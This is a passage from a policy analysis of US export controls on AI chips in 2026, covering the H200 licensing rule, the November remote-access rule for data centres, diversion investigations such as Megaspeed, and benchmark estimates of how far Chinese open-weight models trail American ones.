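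The testing rule also has a financial purpose. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and without the rule Nvidia could ship it straight to China. Because the chips have to enter the United States for testing, they incur a 25% import tariff that the president imposed the day before the rule took effect. The law firm Covington (2026) connects the tariff to Trump's December announcement that the government would receive 25% of the proceeds. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the money when the chips are imported.

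The last conditions concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security, and obtain an account of how the buyer screens its own clients. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also list intended remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia and six other places. This information depends heavily on what a Chinese company chooses to tell its American supplier. The testing laboratory can measure a chip before export, but the rule assigns nobody to visit the data centre afterwards.

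The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, its supplier still faces a presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year.

### What reached China

Covington warned in January that Chinese regulators might limit the trade more than American ones. The Chinese government had reportedly told companies that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases such as university research. Covington's warning proved accurate for most of the year.

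The United States granted its first H200 licences in February, for small amounts. By May it had cleared sales to at least ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing had still not formally approved imports (MLex, 2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that a "very small quantity of chips" had shipped, which he called "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026).

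China loosened its own restrictions slightly over the summer. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported deliveries in August. The United States and China were now both reviewing the chips case by case. H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

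The reported quantities for 2026 differ widely, depending on the stage of the process:

| Stage | Reported number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Allowed by US licences | Up to 100,000 for each company |
| Chinese approvals under discussion in July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 in total |
| In storage in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |
| Received by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each |

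The last three figures come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on unnamed people for the stockpile and the deliveries. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each. Yet a server with eight H200s had cost about 2 million yuan a year earlier, or more than $30,000 per chip, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy around 80,000 chips. Either most of the stockpile consisted of chips that are not included in Nvidia's figure for licensed sales, or the estimate is too high.

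Even the $2.4 billion was only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned the week before, said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had none in its forecast. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The January rule does not obviously explain the halt, because the chips still met both limits.

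Meanwhile, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export limits, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Not all of these orders may be delivered, but their list price is nearly 15 times the quarter's licensed Hopper sales. This suggests that China's supply may depend more on which chips need a licence than on the licensing policy for those that do.

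### The arguments over selling the H200

In the January rule, BIS justifies the change by citing "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. The fuller, commercial argument is that Chinese developers who write their software for American chips will find it harder to switch to others. Nvidia says that its exclusion from China's data centres has helped competitors build larger communities of developers and customers, which they can use to challenge it in other countries. Huang put this more strongly in April 2026, saying that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

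Opponents wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power and preserve the American lead, and they saw the H200 policy as giving part of that lead away. Dario Amodei's comparison with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea dates from the same month as the rule. The opponents have a good case on hardware grounds. Lutnick could defend the H20 as a weak chip, at least for training, but that defense doesn't work for the H200, which matches the H100 in processing speed and exceeds it in memory. By TPP, 100,000 H200s are equivalent to almost 670,000 H20s.

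Kessler's testimony only partly addresses the opponents' concerns. Few chips had arrived by July, mostly because Beijing was holding them back. The United States had licensed far more, so the volume could have grown quickly. "Trivial" sales also can't do much to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so the remark weakens the administration's commercial argument as much as it eases fears about security.

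Beijing's choices are probably the best evidence on the dispute. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could import limited numbers of H200s for training but should favor Chinese processors for inference. The officials were evidently willing to give up some American chips to build a domestic industry, as supporters of the sales had feared. But they made an exception for training, where processing speed matters most and Chinese chips had not caught up. Unofficial prices also suggest that H200s were hard to replace. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier.

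## The November 2026 rule on data centres serving Chinese companies

A Chinese company that can't buy an Nvidia chip may still be able to use one by renting time on it in another country's data centre. The company sends data and receives results over the internet, while the chip stays where it is. The 4,800 limit and the H200 conditions apply to chip shipments, so changing those numbers would not have affected rentals. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes firms that put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies.

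### Why renting was not exporting

This was legal under BIS's reading of its rules. In January 2009 the agency issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the reasoning was that exporting meant sending something abroad, such as a machine or a program, so a company that let foreigners run software on its server without letting them download the code had exported nothing.

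American suppliers already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated this in guidance dated 31 May. A supplier therefore needed a licence to deliver chips to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, but the company could rent identical chips from a Malaysian firm.

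In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would amend export control law to cover remote access. BIS issued its rule in November, before the bill had become law.

### What section 744.24 requires

BIS released the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50) on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order had changed the official term.

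The central provision, section 744.24, covers chips going to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5, a list of states under American arms embargoes that includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' processing scores. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts too.

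*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the goods covered as the chips in entry 3A090 and the computers in entry 4A090, along with related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The older limits on each chip therefore still determine which chips the rule covers, and the new limit sets how much computing from those chips a data centre can provide to Chinese companies before its suppliers need a licence.

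A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a seller's deliberate failure to look. BIS also expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them directly or indirectly. Section 744.24 resembles a catch-all control because it depends on what the seller knows, but it applies only above a stated amount of computing.

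The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips to serve European customers and later serves Chinese ones above the limit, the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved, because the rule treats the change of use as a transfer. This applies even to an owner that had no part in the original export. The rule also covers foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, which normally fall outside US export rules.

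Officials will review applications case by case. That is more lenient than the presumption of denial for a Chinese company that wants to own H200s in Malaysia. BIS may be more lenient about rentals because a contract can end and the operator can cut off a customer, while a government has little control over chips that a customer owns.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a retailer or social network shows its users. BIS says these do not pose the same threat. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the exemption comes with conditions on reporting and due diligence. Preventing misuse of the exemption will depend heavily on those conditions, because a company can easily switch the same chips from running a recommender to training a language model. ByteDance, which created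 TikTok, runs recommenders and trains language models.

Data centres that already provided more than the limit before the rule came out have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This penalty threatens the operator's supply of new chips, so it is likely to be effective against a company that needs each new generation to compete, but much less so against one that already has all the chips it wants.

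### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can provide at most 757 of them to Chinese companies without passing the limit of 12,000,000. That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. At the late-2025 price of a little over $30,000 per chip, the chips would have cost around $25 million.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A chip exactly at the main 3A090 limit | 4,800 | 2,500 |
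| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 56,000 | About 214 |

The first row comes out at exactly 2,500, which may be how the drafters arrived at their figure.

The rule limits speed, so the total computation a customer can do depends on how long the chips run. At 40% of their theoretical speed, which is typical for training, 758 H200s can do about 9.5 trillion trillion operations in a year. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10 trillion trillion operations. In January 2025, BIS proposed to control the parameters of finished models, with a threshold ten times the EU's, which 758 H200s would need more than a decade to reach. By either standard, the new limit is fairly strict for training a large model from scratch.

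The limit is looser for running a model than for training one. At their theoretical ceiling, 758 H200s could generate about 5 million tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier comparison of the H20 and H100, enough for a large commercial service. BIS says in the rule that it wants to prevent use at a level suited to "training or running" advanced models, but a single figure for processing speed doesn't restrict both equally. Aggregate TPP, like TPP, leaves out memory bandwidth.

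The figure also doesn't limit how much a Chinese company can rent in total. The rule counts computing at one data centre or across "linked data centres", not everything a customer uses worldwide. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data over a network as a unified whole. Counting this way suits training reasonably well, because chips that train one large model have to exchange data constantly, which is difficult across separate sites. It suits running finished models less well, because each request can go to a different site.

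The definition could also cover too much. Cloud companies routinely connect their sites and copy data between them so that a failure in one place does not stop the service. BIS may therefore count an operator's ten connected sites as one, even if nobody could train a model across them. In 2023 BIS considered a numerical test, under which a group of chips would count as isolated if its connection to anything outside ran at no more than 1 GB/s. With a similar limit, operators could see more clearly which sites count together. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

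Over time the fixed threshold will also cover smaller installations. Nvidia sells racks of 72 B300-generation chips, and three of these racks already exceed 12,000,000 TPP. As with the old computer limits, officials will have to keep raising the threshold or accept that it applies to a growing number of ordinary customers. But if they raise it as chips improve, they will also allow more computing power.

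### Five countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion". This requirement can apply even if the buyer has no Chinese customers, and it has no aggregate threshold, so it can apply to a single chip. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting other officials.

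Chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. Section 744.24 still applies to the American company if it rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers.

BIS also warns governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, or a lower status in the American export control system. Data centres have no inspectorate like the IAEA, and Washington relies heavily on local authorities to find out what happens inside them.

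In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS had issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and added controls on the unpublished parameters of certain AI models. Close allies were largely free to buy the chips. Most other countries each had a quota of 790 million TPP up to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, though special authorisations could allow more.

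Aggregate TPP was thus already a unit of American policy before November 2026. The regulations also set limits for trusted cloud companies. A copy on CustomsMobile, checked in August 2026, includes a provision that barred certain approved companies from placing more than 25% of their total AI computing power, measured in aggregate TPP, outside a group of favoured countries. That came closer than section 744.24 to limiting the total computing power one organisation controls, which is what matters most. The drawback of the Diffusion Rule was that it rationed chips to dozens of friendly countries to keep chips from a few hostile ones.

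Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Industry and American partners protested, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not repeal the rule for another 18 months, which made it hard for exporters to tell which parts still applied. The November rule formally repeals most of it, including the control on model parameters. It restores the earlier licence requirements for certain groups of countries and adds the five new ones. It also still applies American rules worldwide to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

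### Presuming the worst about a chip

A Chinese firm can also obtain advanced chips by designing them and paying a foreign factory, or foundry, to make them. A chip's TPP is hard to determine before the chip exists as a product, because the designer knows how fast it will be but the foundry has only the layout and whatever the designer discloses. In late 2024 Reuters reported that a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, had been found in a Huawei AI processor, although American rules should have kept TSMC from supplying it.

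In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof with the *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). If a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made with an advanced process, officials presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a, the strictest tier, and was designed for data centres, unless the company shows otherwise.

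An April notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) describes the ways to overcome the presumption. Some depend on whether the chip's designer is on BIS's list of approved designers or is "authorised" because it meets the bureau's criteria. Another relies on an approved packaging company, which can examine the finished silicon that it puts in a protective case.

If the designer has neither status, the test is the number of transistors. The company multiplies the area of each logic die by the number of transistors per square millimetre that the manufacturing process can produce, then adds the results for all the dies in the package. At 100 million per square millimetre, a 300-square-millimetre die would have an estimated 30 billion transistors. Under the January 2025 rule, a chip's estimated total had to be below 30 billion to overcome the presumption. For chips without high-bandwidth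 memory, the ceiling rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Transistor count is a weaker proxy for AI performance than TPP, because a designer can spend transistors on memory, graphics or general-purpose processing. Apple's M4, a chip for laptops and tablets, has 28 billion transistors. BIS accepted this loss of accuracy because a packaging company can check the figure by measuring the die itself, without trusting the designer. The rule also includes future increases to the threshold, which earlier computer limits lacked, so the test should catch fewer ordinary chips as manufacturing improves.

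The November rule removes some of these ways out for designers that are based, or have their ultimate parent, in places where advanced AI chips need a licence. BIS says this gives the government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. TechSpot expects Chinese designers to find it harder to work with TSMC as a result. The licence requirement now covers five more countries, so the change may also affect designers in places like Singapore and Malaysia. For these companies, BIS now relies less on a measurement and more on the designer's nationality, probably because it does not think the measurement is enough.

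### Chips that reached the wrong place

Rental was legal, but some buyers also obtained the chips themselves. The investigation with the largest reported sums concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that provided computing to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. US authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026).

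The Commerce and Justice departments gave their account in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore police checked Megaspeed's premises together. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments promised action on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through the country to Malaysia.

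Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. The figure is the value of the deals, not of any proven diversion. It is nearly 500 times the price of enough H200s to reach the new rule's threshold.

Cases that have led to charges are much smaller. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty after illegally exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that its government later valued at $390 million. Prosecutors bring only the cases they can prove, so these figures are a minimum for the trade and give little indication of its full size.

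### Wrong property, weak enforcement, wrong unit

Commentators tend to call all of these things loopholes, but they are different faults and need different remedies.

| Fault | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The limit measures the wrong property | The A800, which complied because of a slower connection but calculated as fast as the A100 | A better measure |
| Officials do not enforce the limit | Controlled chips that smugglers took to China | Inspections, tracking and prosecutions |
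| The limit applies to the wrong unit | Rented clusters, in which no chip goes to the Chinese user | A limit on combined computing or on the service |

A better formula for TPP would not stop people from smuggling H200s into China, because the existing formula already covers them. More customs officers could not have stopped Chinese companies from renting computing in Malaysia while BIS considered it legal. Neither measure would have changed how many permitted chips a customer could combine. GAO complained about this last problem in 2000, when export controls limited individual machines but buyers could combine many into a cluster.

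The Megaspeed case is confusing because it involves two of these faults. Its rental business was possible because the limits applied to individual chips. The alleged diversion, if it happened, broke rules that already covered the chips, so it would be a failure of enforcement. The November rule addresses each fault separately. Section 744.24 changes the unit from a chip to the computing that a data centre provides, while the licences for five countries let officials examine buyers before chips leave. The rule does little about the choice of property, since it adds up the same TPP scores that earlier rules used.

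A limit on aggregate TPP is also harder to enforce than a limit on each chip. A laboratory can test one chip in an afternoon, but to check aggregate TPP, an official has to know how many chips a data centre has, how many each customer uses, who ultimately owns those customers, and which other sites share the work. Much of this information changes from week to week and exists only in the operator's records.

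### Objections and replies

Chinese officials called the controls "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that the United States still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. The rule calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain the same chips directly. This is a fair defence of the rule's consistency, but it is less persuasive for a Brazilian or Thai company with no Chinese customers, which now has to wait for a licence that its American competitors don't need.

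Industry lawyers dispute what BIS says in the rule about earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about their legal status "significant but contestable assertions". Operators had relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014. Part of the dispute may be over the word "for". The older requirement covered chips "for" companies with Chinese parents, and officials could argue that a cluster built to one Chinese tenant's order was always for that tenant, whoever owned it. If BIS takes that view, it could treat some operators' earlier purchases as violations.

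Nvidia argues that export limits help its Chinese rivals. This applies to Southeast Asia too, because stricter rules give buyers there a reason to consider Chinese chips. That reason is stronger if Chinese factories can make enough chips to export.

Others thought the government had moved too slowly. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of delaying action on Megaspeed. BIS's press release states, very unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end. Trump suggested that Commerce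 Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China.

The Commerce Department did not write the rule but now has to run it, and case-by-case review leaves the outcome of applications to officials, so it is unclear how the rule will work in practice. The president has added to the uncertainty. EconoTimes reported that on 20 November, the day after the rule was published, he said his administration was not letting companies put data centres abroad because China would end up with them all, and promised "tremendous penalties" without giving details. The rule, however, allows such data centres, with a licence where one is needed.

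## What Chinese AI developers achieved under the chip limits

Chinese companies have developed AI under American chip limits for four years, so their results are the best available test of whether limiting chip performance also limits AI capability. In early December 2026, the best Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best American models on sale, although the United States had roughly seven times as much computing power as China. If computing power alone determined AI capability, the lag should have been much longer.

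### Measuring the gap

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with proprietary ones, which companies keep on their own servers. Raschka took each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time, and found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December.

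The result depends on the measurement date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. A lag in months also does not measure the size of the difference. The leading model scored 368, but neither score measures how much more a hacker or a weapons designer could do with the better model. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

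The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI keeps an index that combines many benchmarks, with a separate version for cyber skills. The best open model on the cyber version in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it performed about as well as proprietary models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading models had reached 171. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

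The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own cyber tests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has broadly held since then, as Kimi did about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June.

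Other measures give a similar spread. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of Epoch's own findings. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| What was measured | Source | Lag of open models, in months |
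|---|---|---|
| General capability, Progress Index | Raschka, December 2026 | 3 |
| General capability, Epoch's index | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 on average |
| Length of tasks completed | Mozilla, September 2026 | About 4.4 |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 |
| Cybersecurity | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Cybersecurity | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 |
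| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 |

The difference between public and private benchmark results is the strongest reason to doubt the smaller estimates, because developers can tune a model to a public test and the answers can end up in its training data. Open models also struggled with practical work, even well-defined tasks, when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, according to Mantell and Stewart.

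It is also hard to say whether the gap is closing. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe the projection, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka found the 93-day gap on the projected date.

All these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States, because Chinese companies may have better models that they have not released. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, nearly twice Kimi's lag. American chip limits do not apply to Amazon's data centres in the United States, so a lag of several months is not by itself evidence of a chip shortage.

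### Seven times the hardware

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The ratio is about seven to one. The writer Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* and says American laboratories lead by six to nine months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American hardware advantage at nine to one.

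A country with a seventh of the leader's hardware should be roughly one year behind, provided that its developers have the same algorithms as their rivals. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the country would take about two years to reach the leader's present level. Better algorithms shorten the wait because they reduce the computing needed for a given result. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that this requirement had halved about every eight months, which is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much hardware each year. Multiplied together, the two trends give about a sevenfold gain a year, so the country would reach the leader's present level in about one year.

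This is a crude estimate. Much American hardware serves customers and several laboratories share the rest, so the largest training runs in the two countries may differ by much less than seven to one. The algorithm figure also comes from models released only up to 2023. Still, the estimate suggests that the chip limits would not have held China back by many years even if they had worked perfectly. The lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks is fairly close to what the hardware gap would predict, but a lag of three or four months is clearly shorter.

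The export controls caused only part of the hardware gap. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, were short of computing power because of both the controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

### DeepSeek and the falling cost of training

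The best-known model that a Chinese company trained with limited hardware is DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report says that the company trained it on 2,048 H800s, which complied with the 2022 limits. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $5.6 million. Newspapers repeated that figure widely, but it excludes the earlier research and failed experiments.

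DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. Based on these figures, training took about 3.3 trillion trillion operations, a third of the EU's threshold for high-impact models.

People drew opposite lessons from V3. It showed that a skilled team could build a model close to the frontier with a modest cluster. But it is weak evidence about the 2023 limits, because the H800s it was trained on calculate as fast as H100s. Under those limits, a developer would need nearly 14,000 H20s to match the processing speed of V3's cluster.

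Efficiency gains also spread among developers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. Such gains help Chinese developers reach any fixed level of performance, but American developers can apply the same methods to far more hardware. Efficiency gains therefore make it hard to deny a rival a particular ability, but they do little to remove the leader's advantage.

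### Huawei's slower chips

Chinese developers can also use more chips when each one is slower. Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia, and its Ascend 910C has about 76% of the performance of an H100, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). If that ratio holds for processing speed, the 910C has a TPP of around 12,000, which is two and a half times the main American limit and five times the H20's TPP.

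China can already make a chip faster than the 4,800 limit, so for a single chip the limit is below what the 1995 Stanford study called the lower bound. But China can't make enough of these chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 is also about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output for the year will provide roughly one twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's.

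The two Epoch AI articles evidently use different scales to convert chips into H100s. Somala and Bye rate the new Ascend 950 at half an H100, below the older 910C. Cottier and Bye rate the B300 at 2.5 H100s, while the figures in Somala and Bye's article imply 3.5. Chips differ in how much faster they run when numbers have fewer bits, so a single conversion into H100s hides some of the differences between them.

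Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting them in very large groups. Its planned "SuperPoDs" will hold 8,192 chips each, while Nvidia's fastest connections link the 72 chips of one rack. At seven Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip, a SuperPoD could do about as much arithmetic as 16 of those racks. But connecting thousands of chips to one another at full speed is impractical, so Huawei gives neighbouring chips faster connections than distant ones. Engineers then have to arrange the work so that chips communicate mostly with their neighbours.

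Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate what this approach had produced by November 2026. They looked at Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where four buildings have the dense cooling equipment that AI chips need, and estimated the electrical capacity from the size and number of the cooling units. Three of the buildings seemed to be running. They inferred from Huawei's sales over time that these three held about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably among the largest AI data centres in China, and it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

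Slower chips need more electricity for the same work, which matters less in China than elsewhere. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a boom in power plant construction that could help the country narrow the gap. Manufacturing holds Huawei back. Its factory partner, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC because the United States and its allies restrict sales of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

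The TPP limit on what Nvidia may sell would matter little if Chinese factories could make equivalent chips in quantity, so it depends on a separate control over chipmaking tools. That control is closer to the nuclear suppliers' approach of restricting the equipment used to make a weapon. Because the two controls work together, the effect of the chip threshold is harder to test on its own.

DeepSeek seems to have concluded that efficiency is not enough. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. If each counts as half an H100, the chips would provide about 40 times the computing power DeepSeek used to train V3.

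### Learning from American models

A developer can also save computing power by training on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation. The developer benefits from the long trial and error that the stronger model's makers have already funded. Chip limits do not block this method, because no chip has to cross a border.

Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt distillation by Chinese laboratories as well as tighten the chip controls. In February 2026 the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges does not show how much they improved any model. But distillation would help explain why Chinese models stay close behind US models without overtaking them, since a developer that learns mainly from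 a rival's released models will usually stay a few months behind them.

### Serving users and running experiments

The hardware gap probably matters more for running a finished model than for training it. The quality of the best model rises slowly with computing power, and a better algorithm can make up for a smaller training run. But every answer to a user takes computing power, so the amount of work that copies of a model can do rises in direct proportion to the computing power available. A company with a seventh of the chips can serve roughly a seventh as many users with the same model.

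Parrack argues that this is the main American advantage. More computing power lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, which speeds up the development of its next model. It also lets the country deploy more AI workers in the economy or the armed forces. On this view, the number of months separating two countries' best models is a poor guide to the balance of power, because countries with equally good models could still differ greatly in how much they can use them.

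The seven-to-one ratio may understate the difference in capacity to serve users. Bogaart and colleagues note that newer chips can improve at running models by much more than their raw speed suggests, and American companies have more of the newest chips. The H20s that Chinese companies bought before April 2025 reduce the difference, since their fast memory suits them to running models.

More users can also lead to better models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies with closed models will pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. If so, Chinese developers that lack the chips to serve more users now will have less feedback to train on later, and the model gap could widen some years after the controls began.

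Chinese developers' own statements mostly fit this picture. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having used less computing power in training than leading proprietary developers. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote enormous computing power to next-generation research, while meeting customers' demand used most of his own team's.

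Companies that want state support or looser American rules have reasons to complain of a chip shortage. The V3.2 report is more convincing than most such complaints because DeepSeek admitted a specific weakness in its own product. Lin's remark is useful because it describes how a shortage of chips for serving customers can leave fewer for research, an effect that benchmark scores reveal only after a delay.

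### Why the gap stayed small

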